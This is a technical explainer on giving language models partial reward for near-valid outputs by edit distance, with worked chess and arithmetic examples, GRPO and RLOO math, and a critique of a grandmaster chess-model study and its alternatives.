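# Partial credit for near-valid language-model outputs: rewards based on edit distance to the nearest valid answer

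## How a reward trains a language model, and what binary scoring leaves out

A language model writes text one token (a small piece of text) at a time, drawing each from a learned probability distribution. Most of what it writes has no exact standard of correctness, but some of it does. A chess move has to be legal, an arithmetic expression has to equal the requested number, program code has to run and pass its tests, and a tool call (a request to another piece of software) has to match the format that software requires. An ordinary program can check these outputs and return a number. Developers can then train the model on that number by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

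The simplest score is a binary reward, 1 for an output that the checker accepts and 0 for anything else. Part of its appeal is that a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a second neural network trained to imitate human judgement, as Wolfe points out in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, an overview of the field's most common training algorithm. Partial credit instead gives a smaller reward to an output that breaks the rules but is close to one that obeys them. Closeness here usually means edit distance to the nearest valid answer, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into that answer.

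### Malformed, invalid and valid outputs

Chess is convenient for illustrating the distinctions because every position has a finite list of legal moves and a program can decide exactly whether a move is legal. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives these reasons for using chess as a testbed. Suppose a model is asked for White's first move and answers in standard algebraic notation, where N stands for a knight and a letter and digit name the square it moves to.

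- "Nf" is **malformed**. It breaks off before naming a full square, so a parser can make nothing of it.
- "Nf4" is **invalid**. It parses as "knight to f4", but neither white knight can reach f4 from where it stands.
- "Nf3" is **valid**. The rule checker accepts it.

"Nf4" is also a near miss, since changing one character makes it legal. Whether a move is malformed depends on the notation. Zhang and colleagues require moves to be written as a pair of squares, so the knight move "Nf3" becomes "g1f3". Under that rule, "Nf3" is malformed even though chess players would understand it.

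Researchers differ on whether malformed and illegal moves should get different scores. Zhang and colleagues give both the same fixed penalty. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) train small models to imitate individual grandmasters. They score malformed moves below illegal ones and grade the illegal ones by edit distance.

A valid output can still be a bad one. In chess, if White opens by pushing the f-pawn one square and Black replies by pushing the king's pawn two, White may legally push the g-pawn two squares, which lets Black's queen give checkmate on the next move. A legality checker gives the g-pawn move full reward. Frisoni and colleagues accept this deliberately. Their reward depends only on the next move's notation and legality, because a reward for playing strength would push all their models towards the same optimal play and erase the personal styles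 they wanted to keep. Measuring strength requires a separate metric, such as average centipawn loss, which is the average amount by which a player's moves worsen their position, as estimated by a chess engine in hundredths of a pawn.

In an arithmetic puzzle, any valid answer is also a good one. If the task is to make 22 from 3, 5 and 7, then "3*5+" is malformed, "3+5*7" is invalid because it equals 38, and "3*5+7" is valid because it equals 22. A rise in the share of valid outputs is therefore a much bigger achievement here than in a task where a valid output can still be poor.

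### One training step

In reinforcement learning the model under training goes by the name of the policy. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, produces the output $y$ when given the prompt $x$. One step of training then runs as follows. The trainer takes a prompt and samples a group of $G$ outputs from the policy. The checker gives each output a reward $r_i$. The trainer turns each reward into an advantage $A_i$, which measures how much better that output scored than its group did on average, and moves the parameters in the direction

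$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

The gradient term is the change in parameters that would make output $y_i$ more likely. The advantage scales this change, so a positive value makes the output more likely, a negative value makes it less likely, and a larger magnitude strengthens the effect (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

With raw rewards of 1 and 0, the update would raise the probability of valid outputs, while invalid ones would contribute nothing, and it would vary a great deal from one batch to the next. Subtracting an average reward as a baseline reduces this noise, and it leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the output being scored.

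REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) takes that independence literally and compares each output with the mean of the *others*:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) used this estimator to train language models on human preferences and found that it beat Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the more elaborate method that was standard at the time.

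Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) came out the same month, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO needs a second large network to predict how well an output will score, and GRPO dispenses with it by using the group itself as the yardstick. It subtracts the group mean $\mu$ and then divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

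Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that $r_i - \mu$ equals the RLOO advantage times $(G-1)/G$, a constant that the learning rate can absorb. The only substantive difference between the two advantages is therefore the division by $\sigma$.

Both methods give every token of an output the same advantage. If a model writes "Nf4" character by character and only the "4" is wrong, the "N" and the "f" still receive the same advantage as the "4".

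Most descriptions of the training objective add one more term, the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler), which is a cost for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy of the policy from before this training began. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

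This objective favors outputs that earn reward but penalizes the model for making them much more probable than the reference model would. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. RLOO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing advantages, whereas GRPO keeps it as a separate term. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many projects that train on verifiable rewards now omit the penalty. The design of the reward then matters more, because no term pulls the policy back toward the reference model if the reward encourages odd outputs.

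### One valid output among eight

Suppose the policy samples eight answers for the opening position in chess. One is the legal move "Nf3", six are illegal moves such as "Nf4" and "Qh5" (the queen's path is blocked), and one is the malformed "Nf". The binary reward is 1 for "Nf3" and 0 for the other seven.

The mean is $1/8 = 0.125$. The standard deviation of a set of ones and zeros with mean $\mu$ is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which here is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The valid move gets $0.875/0.331 \approx +2.65$, and each failure gets $-0.125/0.331 \approx -0.38$.

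| Output | Kind | Binary reward | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nf3 | valid | 1 | +2.65 | +1.00 |
| Nf4, Qh5 and four others | invalid | 0 | −0.38 each | −0.14 each |
| Nf | malformed | 0 | −0.38 | −0.14 |

Within each column, the advantages add up to zero, and the valid move's advantage is seven times as large in magnitude as that of any one failure. The exact GRPO figures depend on how the standard deviation is computed. Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, which would give +2.47 and −0.35. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the factors that affect how informative the estimate is.

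For binary rewards, Bay and Yearick show that the GRPO update on one prompt equals exactly $\sigma$ times the difference between the average gradient of the correct outputs and the average gradient of the incorrect ones. For a given difference, the update is largest when half the outputs are correct, at $\sigma = 0.5$, and a group with one correct output in eight yields about two thirds of that maximum. Without the division by $\sigma$, the multiplier becomes $\sigma^2$, and the same group yields only 44% of the maximum. GRPO therefore gives more weight to rare successes than RLOO does, relative to prompts of middling difficulty.

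If the one valid output had failed too, the group would be an **all-fail group**, meaning one with no valid outputs. Under a binary reward, all eight rewards would be 0. Every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be 0. The standard deviation would also be 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The policy would learn nothing about chess from that prompt. (A KL penalty, if there is one, may still move the parameters, but only back towards the reference model.) The advantages are also 0 when all eight outputs are valid, but this does less harm because the policy can already do the task.

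### How often every sample fails

If the policy produces a valid output with probability $p$ and the samples are independent, all $G$ samples in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. With groups of eight, a prompt that the policy gets right 5% of the time produces an all-fail group about two-thirds of the time. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups are all-fail, so the binary reward is least informative on the prompts where the policy has the most to learn.

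Bay and Yearick calculated what this means for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that lists an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate on each, measured over 64 attempts. With groups of eight, on average 44% of the problems would yield a unanimous group and hence no update. With groups of 64, the figure falls to 17%. These calculations assume fixed success rates, but a policy's success rates shift as it trains. Unanimous groups were also common in an actual training run. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, recorded 800 groups of four while training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school arithmetic problems. Every answer failed in 54.75% of the groups and every answer was correct in another 14.5%, which left fewer than a third to learn from. This was a single run with a small group size, so the exact percentages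 may not hold for other runs.

An average success rate can hide how often groups are unanimous. Nie and colleagues measured a mean success rate of 32.5% at the start of training. If every prompt had that rate, 56% of groups of two would be unanimous. In fact 90% were, because the model never solved 57.5% of the prompts in the sample and always solved 22.5%. Larger groups help with prompts the model solves occasionally, but not with those it never solves.

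There is a standard measure that captures the same thing from the other side. **Pass@k** is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled outputs is correct. With independent samples it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so the chance of an all-fail group of size $G$ is just one minus pass@G. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took the measure from earlier work on generating programs and gave it the estimator that most papers now use. Draw $n$ outputs for a problem, with $n$ at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

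$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible $k$-output subsets that contain no correct output. For the chess group above, with $n=8$ and $c=1$, pass@1 is 0.125 and pass@4 is 0.5. Plugging the observed rate of one in eight into $1-(1-p)^4$ would give 0.41 instead, an instance of the bias that Chen and colleagues warn against. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds the reminder that the formula assumes independent draws from the model for the same prompt.

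The gap between pass@1 and pass@k for large $k$ can be wide. Chen and colleagues reported that their Codex model solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. This gap matters for judging any reward because training may raise pass@1 only by making the policy repeat more often the answers it already found occasionally, and pass@100 then barely changes. If training lets the policy find new answers, pass@100 should rise too.

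### Ranking the failures

A binary reward therefore discards information in both mixed and all-fail groups. In a mixed group, it gives "Nf4" the same −0.38 as "Qh5" and the broken "Nf", although "Nf4" is one character away from a legal move. In an all-fail group, every output gets the same reward, so the group provides no training signal.

Partial credit is an attempt to recover some of the information that binary scoring discards. It is a form of **reward shaping**, which means changing or adding to a task's reward to make learning easier. The standard motivation is that a shaped reward can give feedback on approximations before the first full success. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained models to produce one particular film quotation and at first rewarded only the exact quotation. A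 model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned the task after about 40 steps without progress, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. They then tried a shaped reward based on edit distance to the quotation.

Whether partial credit is worth giving depends on two questions. The first is whether ranking the failures helps. A policy that gets more reward for "Nf4" than for "Qh5" might reach legal moves sooner, or produce more of them in the end, than one that gets nothing for either. But it may not, because two strings can differ by only a few characters even when the model would have to know a lot to get from one to the other.

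Partial credit may also pull the model towards failures, because advantages within a group add up to zero. If the outputs in an all-fail group receive different scores, at least one has a positive advantage, and the update makes that output more likely even though the checker rejected it. For example, if "Nf4" scores highest among eight illegal moves, the policy will write "Nf4" more often. That may help it find the legal move "Nf3", or it may keep writing "Nf4".

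## The reward for legal chess moves: formula, worked example and results

The reward that Frisoni and colleagues designed for chess ranks "Nf4" above "Qh5". They built it for ten small language models, each trained on the games of one grandmaster, and then combined five of these experts into a single player. Each expert has about 50 million parameters and writes one character at a time from a set of 32. Its only input is the transcript of the game so far, so it has to infer from the moves where every piece stands. An expert can therefore pick up a grandmaster's habits and still attempt an illegal move, such as moving a bishop through a pawn.

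Training has two stages. In the first, the expert learns to predict the next character in its grandmaster's games. This teaches legality only indirectly, since the games show legal moves but don't identify which moves are illegal. The second stage uses GRPO to make legal moves more likely.

### Two terms added together

For a position $s$ and a candidate move $m$, the reward is the sum of a syntax term and a legality term:

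$$r(s,m) = \rho_{\text{synt}}(m) + \rho_{\text{leg}}(s,m)$$

$$\rho_{\text{synt}}(m) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } m \text{ is malformed} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \rho_{\text{leg}}(s,m) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m \text{ is legal in } s \\ 0.5 - d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the edit distance from $m$ to the nearest legal move, normalised to run from 0 (identical strings) to 1 (nothing in common).

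An illegal move always has $d$ above 0, so a well-formed illegal move scores between −0.5 and just under 0.5. If both terms apply to malformed text, as the formula implies, malformed outputs score between −1.5 and just under −0.5. The score ranges for legal, illegal and malformed outputs therefore don't overlap, and a legal move scores more than 0.5 above any illegal move. Because the terms are added, even malformed text scores higher the closer it is to a legal move, whereas a gated reward would give no partial credit to output that didn't parse.

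The paper's text gives a different range for illegal moves, from −1 to 0, which would fit a legality term of $-d$, without the 0.5. The discrepancy has no effect in an all-fail group, because it shifts all eight rewards by the same 0.5 and GRPO subtracts the mean. It matters when a group contains a legal move, because that move's reward is 1 in both versions, while illegal moves get 0.5 more under the formula. The formula therefore puts a near miss's reward much closer to that of a legal move.

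### Scoring illegal first moves

White has 20 legal first moves. Sixteen are pawn moves such as "e4", and four are the knight moves "Na3", "Nc3", "Nf3" and "Nh3". The scores below assume that the edit distance between an illegal move and a legal one is divided by the length of the longer string, which is a common way to normalise it.

| Output | What is wrong with it | Nearest legal move | $d$ | Reward |
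|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nf3 | nothing | itself | 0 | 1.00 |
| Nf4 | no knight can reach f4 | Nf3 | 1/3 | 0.17 |
| e5 | the pawn would advance three squares | e3 or e4 | 1/2 | 0.00 |
| Qh5 | White's own pawn blocks the queen | h3, h4 or Nh3 | 2/3 | −0.17 |
| O-O | two pieces stand between king and rook | all 20 tie | 3/3 | −0.50 |
| Nf | it stops before naming a square | Nf3 | 1/3 | −0.83 |

"Nf4" and "e5" are each one character away from a legal move, but "e5" scores less because one wrong character is half of a two-character move. Castling, written "O-O", shares no character with any legal first move, so it gets the lowest score an illegal move can have, although it is an ordinary move a few turns later, once the bishop and knight have left the back rank.

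The reward measures how closely an answer's spelling matches a legal move, which can differ from how well the answer reflects the rules of chess. From its starting square, the queen could reach h5 if the pawn on e2 were out of the way, but it could not reach h4 in one move even on an empty board. Yet "Qh4" scores 0.17 and "Qh5" scores −0.17, because deleting the Q from "Qh4" leaves the legal pawn move "h4". A model that switched from "Qh5" to "Qh4" would therefore earn a higher reward for an answer that shows less understanding of how queens move.

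The scale is also coarse. Under this normalisation, an illegal first move of two or three characters can score only 0.17, 0, −0.17 or −0.5. "Nf4", "Nf5", "Qh4" and "Bc4" all score 0.17. Frisoni and colleagues describe a version of this problem in positions with many near-legal alternatives, where several illegal moves receive similar intermediate rewards and the partial credit distinguishes less well between them.

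### What the starting rewards imply

For each position, the trainer sampled eight candidate moves. One version of the paper lists 6,000 steps of imitation training followed by 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with a KL coefficient of 0.06, 1.5 times the value in *DeepSeekMath*. The mean reward rose for all ten experts. At the start, it ranged from −0.603 for the expert trained on Viswanathan Anand's games to −0.279 for the one trained on Fabiano Caruana's. At the end, it ranged from 0.006 for the Alireza Firouzja expert to 0.498 for the Hikaru Nakamura expert.

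These starting values are surprisingly low. A well-formed move cannot score below −0.5, so a mean of −0.603 is possible only if some samples were malformed. The malformed share must be at least about 10%, and it can be that low only if every other sample is an illegal move with nothing in common with any legal one. More plausibly, illegal moves average about 0 and malformed ones about −1. In that case at least 60% of the samples must be malformed, and the share rises with each legal move, because its +1 has to be offset.

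Assuming that every failure received the worst score gives the highest possible share of legal samples.

| Expert and stage | Mean reward | Highest legal share if failures score −1.5 | If failures score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anand, start | −0.603 | 36% | 20% |
| Caruana, start | −0.279 | 49% | 36% |
| Firouzja, end | 0.006 | 60% | 50% |
| Nakamura, end | 0.498 | 80% | 75% |

The Firouzja expert's final mean of 0.006 does not show that it played mostly legal moves, although the paper treats positive final values as a sign of this. The mean is equally compatible with 60% of its samples being legal and with none being legal, since a policy that wrote only "e5" in the opening position would score 0. The Nakamura expert's 0.498 is stronger evidence. If its illegal outputs scored no higher than "Nf4", at least 40% of its samples must have been legal.

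In general, partial credit can let the mean reward rise a long way without any more valid outputs, because malformed text has turned into near misses. Here, going from the malformed "Nf" to the near miss "Nf4" adds a full point, more than the 0.83 for going from "Nf4" to the valid "Nf3". A reward curve therefore needs a separate count of valid outputs alongside it.

The low starting rewards are also hard to reconcile with how the same experts played. Before reinforcement learning, the Anand expert won or drew two thirds of its games against the chess engine Stockfish at one of its weakest levels. If an illegal move loses the game, at least two thirds of its games contained none. Over 40 moves, that requires each move to be legal about 99% of the time, but at most 36% of moves in the training samples were legal. Using the reward range in the paper's text instead of the formula raises the 36%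 to 47%, still far below 99%, although it would allow a mean reward of −0.603 without malformed samples.

Sampling probably explains part of it. The eight candidates must differ during training, so the trainer draws them with some randomness, and one unlikely character can ruin a character-level model's move. In a game, the expert may instead play its most probable move. The trainer may also have cut candidates off too early or let them run on, which would make sound moves look malformed. Either way, much of the early gain in reward may have come from learning to write one complete move under the training conditions rather than from learning where the pieces can go.

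### Legality rose, and so did draws

Frisoni and colleagues measured legality as the percentage of games that ended for a reason other than an illegal move by the model. By that measure, nine of the ten experts improved after reinforcement learning. The test is demanding because one illegal move in a long game counts as a failure, and it is better evidence than the reward curves.

The effect on game results was less favourable. The paper awards 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a draw, and reports the total as a percentage. Averaging its figures over the ten experts gives the following.

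| Against Stockfish level 1 | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 54.2% | 51.4% |
| Draws | 15.5% | 19.8% |
| Losses | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| Tournament score | 61.9 | 61.3 |

After reinforcement learning, every expert drew more often, and eight of the ten won less often. The paper's table shows that five experts' scores rose and five fell, although the text says that most improved. In the games they examined, Frisoni and colleagues found that the experts played more cautiously, often reaching winning positions but failing to deliver checkmate. The versions trained only by imitation took more risks.

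Some of the extra draws have a more innocent explanation. Games that used to end with an illegal move now continue, and some of them will end in a draw. This can explain only part of the increase, because draws rose by 4.3 percentage points while losses fell by 1.5. On balance, most of the extra draws replaced wins.

The reward ignores the quality of legal moves, so an aimless king move earns as much as a move that forces checkmate. Frisoni and colleagues suggest adding a reward for the game's result in future work. In preliminary experiments, they had already tried a reward based on Stockfish's evaluation of each move, but it barely improved accuracy or legality. The legality reward is meant to preserve the grandmasters' styles, but the evidence that it does is incomplete. The main results table in one version of the paper shows how often each expert matched its grandmaster's actual move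 before and after imitation training (47.2% and 49.3% for Magnus Carlsen), but not after reinforcement learning.

### The missing comparison with a binary reward

These results cannot show that partial credit helped, because Frisoni and colleagues did not train a control group of experts with a binary reward (1 for legal moves and 0 for everything else). They compared reinforcement learning with no reinforcement learning. A binary reward might have raised legality just as much.

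There is some reason to think that a binary reward would have done nearly as well. Partial credit helps most when all eight candidates fail, and how often that happened depends on the legality rate, which the paper's figures leave uncertain. If 30% of samples were legal in every position, only 6% of groups would have had no legal move, and the expert could have learned from a binary reward in nearly all the others. If the rate was 99%, as the games suggest, 92% of groups would have contained only legal moves, and neither reward would have taught the expert anything in those groups. The case for partial credit would be much stronger if the rate was 5% or below, or if it varied so much that the expert almost never found a legal move in some positions.

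Even a comparison with a binary reward would not show how much the edit distance contributes, because the reward has two graded parts. The syntax penalty separates malformed text from everything else, and the edit distance ranks the rest. If most early failures were malformed, the penalty may account for nearly all of the reward's effect. Isolating the effect of edit distance would require a third set of experts whose reward keeps the syntax penalty but gives every illegal move the same score. All three sets would have to start from the same imitation-trained models, preferably with several random seeds, since Frisoni and colleagues used only one (960).

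### Why not just forbid illegal moves?

To find the nearest legal move, the trainer needs a list of all the legal moves. The trainer can also use that list to prevent illegal moves through constrained decoding, which blocks every continuation that breaks the rules while the model is writing.

Restricting a character-level chess model to legal moves is simple and requires no further training. At each step, the program sets the probability of every character that cannot continue a legal move to zero and rescales the rest. At White's first move, it allows only "N" or one of the file letters "a" to "h" as the first character. After "N" it allows "a", "c", "f" or "h", and after "Nf" it allows only "3", so the model cannot output "Nf4".

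Frisoni and colleagues tested both methods, separately and together. These are the average tournament scores of the five experts they chose for the combined player.

| | No reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Free decoding | 64.1 | 63.6 |
| Constrained decoding | 77.1 | 77.5 |

Constrained decoding raises the score by 13.0 points for experts trained by imitation alone and by 13.9 points for those also trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning lowers the score by 0.5 points under free decoding and raises it by 0.4 under constrained decoding. (The paper's text gives different gains, which do not match its table.) The variation in scores over ten evaluation runs suggests a standard error of about 0.8 points for the difference under free decoding, so the 0.5-point drop is indistinguishable from no effect. The 0.4-point gain is just as small, while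 the gains from constrained decoding are far larger than the standard error.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how many games ended on an illegal move. If those games counted as losses and would otherwise have gone like the rest, a drop from 77.1 to 64.1 means that about 17% of games ended that way. The same calculation gives 18% for the experts with reinforcement learning. These estimates could be off by a point or more and do not overturn the direct measurement of legality, but they suggest that for these five the improvement was small compared with the problem that remained. Weaker play is not a good explanation for the flat score, because the two sets of experts were almost equally strong with illegal moves ruled out.

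The objection therefore holds for playing strength. Constrained decoding does have a weakness, though. Because it works one character at a time, it can steer the model into a move to which the model gave a low probability. Suppose an expert gives the illegal move "Nf4" a probability of 50%, "e4" 40% and "Nf3" 10%. The first character is "N" 60% of the time, and "Nf3" is then the only legal move with any probability. The constrained expert therefore plays "Nf3" 60% of the time, although it gave "e4" four times the probability. Training could in principle avoid this by moving probability away from "Nf4" beforehand. The gain of 0.4 points suggests that either the distortion was minor in these games or the training did little to correct it.

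### Play without a list of legal moves

Frisoni and colleagues reply that constraints are not always available. They want legality to be *intrinsic*, a property of the model itself that doesn't depend on outside help. Their example is the chess competition in Kaggle's Game Arena, where language models play each other without being given a list of legal moves. A model gets three retries per position and forfeits the game if all four attempts fail.

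The reward requires the list of legal moves only during training, whereas constrained decoding requires it at every move of every game, along with control over how the model picks each character. Developers who use a model through a commercial interface often lack that control.

The number of retries strongly affects how much intrinsic legality matters in such a setting. If a single illegal move loses the game, a model that makes legal moves 99% of the time will lose about a third of its 40-move games that way. With four independent attempts per move, a model that is legal 90% of the time will forfeit about 0.4% of those games, and one that is legal 60% of the time will forfeit about 65%. The true forfeit rates would be higher because real attempts are not independent. A model that has misplaced a bishop, for example, is likely to make the same mistake again. Still, a rule like Kaggle's mainly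 penalises models with serious legality problems.

The paper's own results also count against the reply. The reply relies on the case of free decoding with no list, where reinforcement learning improved legality but not the score. An organiser who disqualifies players for illegal moves might still reasonably prefer the trained experts, but these results give no reason to prefer them if the only goal is to win games.

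### Putting the legal moves in the prompt

Instead of constraining decoding, one can write the legal moves into the prompt and ask the model to choose one. This still needs the list during play, but it needs no control over the model's character-by-character choices, so it works through an ordinary text interface. It doesn't guarantee a legal move, because the model can still output one that isn't on the list.

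In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train general-purpose language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on chess puzzles. Each prompt gave the position in a compact text notation, followed by every legal move. They tested the effect of removing the legal moves on two models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Both learned with the list in the prompt but learned nothing meaningful without it.

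Hwang and colleagues used a dense reward in this experiment, so the failure was not due to a binary reward. Their reward scored each move by the probability of winning after it, as estimated by a separate chess network. It makes fine distinctions between good and bad legal moves, but it does not distinguish nearly legal moves from other illegal ones. If partial credit for illegal moves could help anywhere in chess, it might have helped here, but none of these studies tried it.

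There is reason to doubt that it would have been enough. Hwang and colleagues also gave six models a position and between one and five legal moves, and asked for the resulting position. All six scored 0.0%. A model that cannot track a piece as it moves could learn from edit distance which strings look like chess moves, but it would still have to work out from those scores how the board determines which moves are legal. The grandmaster experts are a small fraction of the size, but they had already trained only on chess games before receiving the reward.

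The dense reward generally led to higher puzzle accuracy than a binary reward for finding the best move, and two of the three models failed completely with the binary reward. But even the best runs levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved. The models were small by present standards, so the results are weak evidence of what larger ones can do. The dense reward came from a network trained on 15 billion positions and moves labelled by Stockfish, so every score carried information about chess, whereas an edit distance measures similarity in spelling and reflects chess only through the list of legal moves.

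The list can also reveal more than which moves are legal. In standard notation, a plus sign marks a check and a hash sign marks checkmate. One of the prompts that Hwang and colleagues reproduce has "Qg7#" among the legal moves, which reveals that this move wins at once. They found that performance fell substantially when they wrote moves as pairs of squares, and they suspect this is because that notation was less common in the models' pretraining data. The loss of these hints may be another reason. Zhang and colleagues used pairs of squares to remove the hints.

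### Shrinking the list to force new attempts

Zhang and colleagues go further by using the list to control what the model tries. Their method, Verbalized Action Masking (VAM), puts a list of allowed moves in the prompt, gives the same fixed penalty to anything outside it, and removes moves from the list as the model tries them.

Suppose Stockfish rates "d4" as the best first move, and a group of samples contains only "e4" and "Nf3". The trainer removes those two from the list of allowed moves and prompts the model again with the remaining 18. It repeats this until the model picks "d4" or reaches the limit on rounds. Each round forms its own group for GRPO, and allowed moves get rewards based on Stockfish's estimate of the expected result, counting a draw as half a win. If the model repeats "e4" in the second round, it gets the penalty because the prompt no longer allows that move, even though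 it is legal in chess.

A group can lack a training signal because every answer fails, or because the model chose the same legal move eight times and all the rewards are equal. Edit distance doesn't help in the second case. Removing the repeated move from the list means the next group must either contain a different answer or incur the penalty.

In tests on 10,000 puzzle positions, VAM reached higher accuracy than ordinary GRPO for both Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues trained, and the 3-billion-parameter model with VAM beat the 7-billion-parameter model without it. In full games against weak Stockfish opponents, models trained with VAM also lost fewer centipawns per move. The ordinary GRPO models also had the legal moves in their prompts, so the puzzle comparison measures the benefit of shrinking the list but not the benefit of providing it. The comparison also didn't include a reward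 with partial credit, so it is unclear whether rewarding near misses would help a model that already has the legal moves in its prompt.

| Where the list of legal moves goes | Does play require the list? | Can the model still play an illegal move? |
|---|---|---|
| Into the reward, to find the nearest legal move | No | Yes |
| Into the decoder, to block other characters | Yes, plus control over decoding | No |
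| Into the prompt, as in VAM | Yes | Yes |

All three require a list of the legal moves. Zhang and colleagues name this as the main limit of VAM, which would need a way to generate candidates in tasks with very large sets of possible actions. The chess reward has the same limit, though less obviously. With 20 legal moves, a program can measure the distance to each one and keep the smallest, but a programming problem has infinitely many correct solutions, so the nearest one is much harder to find.

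## Measuring how far an output is from valid

The edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) between two strings can be computed quickly with a small table, because it follows from the distances between their prefixes. Trying every sequence of insertions, deletions and substitutions would be slow even for short strings.

### Filling in the table

Write $D(i,j)$ for the distance between the first $i$ characters of a string $a$ and the first $j$ characters of a string $b$. Getting from nothing to $j$ characters takes $j$ insertions, and getting from $i$ characters to nothing takes $i$ deletions, so $D(0,j)=j$ and $D(i,0)=i$. Every other cell depends on three neighbours:

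$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,j) + 1 & \text{(delete } a_i\text{)} \\ D(i,j-1) + 1 & \text{(insert } b_j\text{)} \\ D(i-1,j-1) + [a_i \neq b_j] & \text{(keep or substitute)} \end{cases}$$

The bracket is 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they match. Here is the table for the illegal first move "Nf4" and the legal move "e4".

| | (nothing) | e | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
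| N | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| f | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | **2** |

The bottom-right cell could be 3 (from above), 4 (from the left) or 2 (from the diagonal, which adds nothing because both strings end in "4"). The distance is the smallest of these, 2, and the two edits are deleting the "N" and changing "f" to "e". Comparing the strings position by position would find no match, because the extra letter shifts the "4" one place along. "Nf3" is only one edit from "Nf4", so it is the nearer legal move.

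Edits don't all have to count as 1. Gorbachev (2026) points out in *Edit Distance Approximation* that some typing errors are more likely than others. The same table works with a separate weight for each edit, so a trainer could, for instance, give a wrong piece more weight than a wrong rank.

### Dividing by length

Dividing the distance by the length of the longer string, as in the scores for illegal first moves, gives longer outputs a smaller penalty for each error. The penalty for one wrong character is 1/2 in a two-character pawn move, 1/5 in "3+5*7" and 1/200 in a 200-character tool call, although one missing bracket can make the whole call useless. Raw edit counts favour short outputs instead, because a long output has more places to go wrong.

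The nearest valid answer can differ between the two scales. Suppose a three-character output is two substitutions away from one valid answer and three insertions away from another that is six characters long. The first is nearer by raw count (2 against 3), but the second is nearer after division (3/6 against 2/3). A reward's definition should therefore state whether the trainer picks the nearest valid answer before or after dividing.

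### One reference answer

The simplest target is a single string. Clay and colleagues used one for their film quotation, which has only one correct answer. Most tasks have several. If the task is to make 22 from 3, 5 and 7, "7+5*3" is as good as "3*5+7", but four of its five characters are different. The trainer can avoid penalising it by running the checker first and giving full reward to anything that passes, but this does not help near misses. "7-5*3" is one character from a correct answer, and a trainer that compares it only with "3*5+7" would count it as four characters off.

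*Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) used negative edit distance to a reference as a training reward for speech recognition and translation. Standard training for these tasks treats every output except the reference as equally wrong. The paper's method trains the model to predict randomly edited versions of the reference, rather than outputs sampled from the model. It chooses a version $e$ edits away with probability proportional to $\exp(-e/\tau)$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how many edits are typical.

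Norouzi and colleagues estimate that a reference of $m$ symbols, from a vocabulary of $v$, has about $(2m+1)v$ damaged versions one edit away. For a three-character chess move and the 32 characters that the grandmaster models use, that is 224 versions. At $\tau = 1$ each has about 37% of the reference's probability, so together they are about 82 times as likely as the reference. In the experiments, the best settings put so much weight on damaged versions that the model rarely saw an intact reference, but they still beat standard training on both tasks.

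This is decent evidence that near misses carry information about the target. It transfers only partly to exact rules, because a transcript with one wrong word is still useful but an illegal move is not. Norouzi and colleagues also show that the damaged-reference distribution maximizes a reinforcement-learning objective that adds a bonus for varied output, weighted by $\tau$. A policy that reached this optimum at $\tau = 1$ would keep writing mostly near misses.

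### A list of valid answers

For a list $V(x)$ of all valid answers to a prompt $x$, the distance to the nearest one is

$$d(y) = \min_{v \in V(x)} D(y, v).$$

This is cheap for chess. Comparing a three-character output with all 20 legal first moves means filling in 132 table cells.

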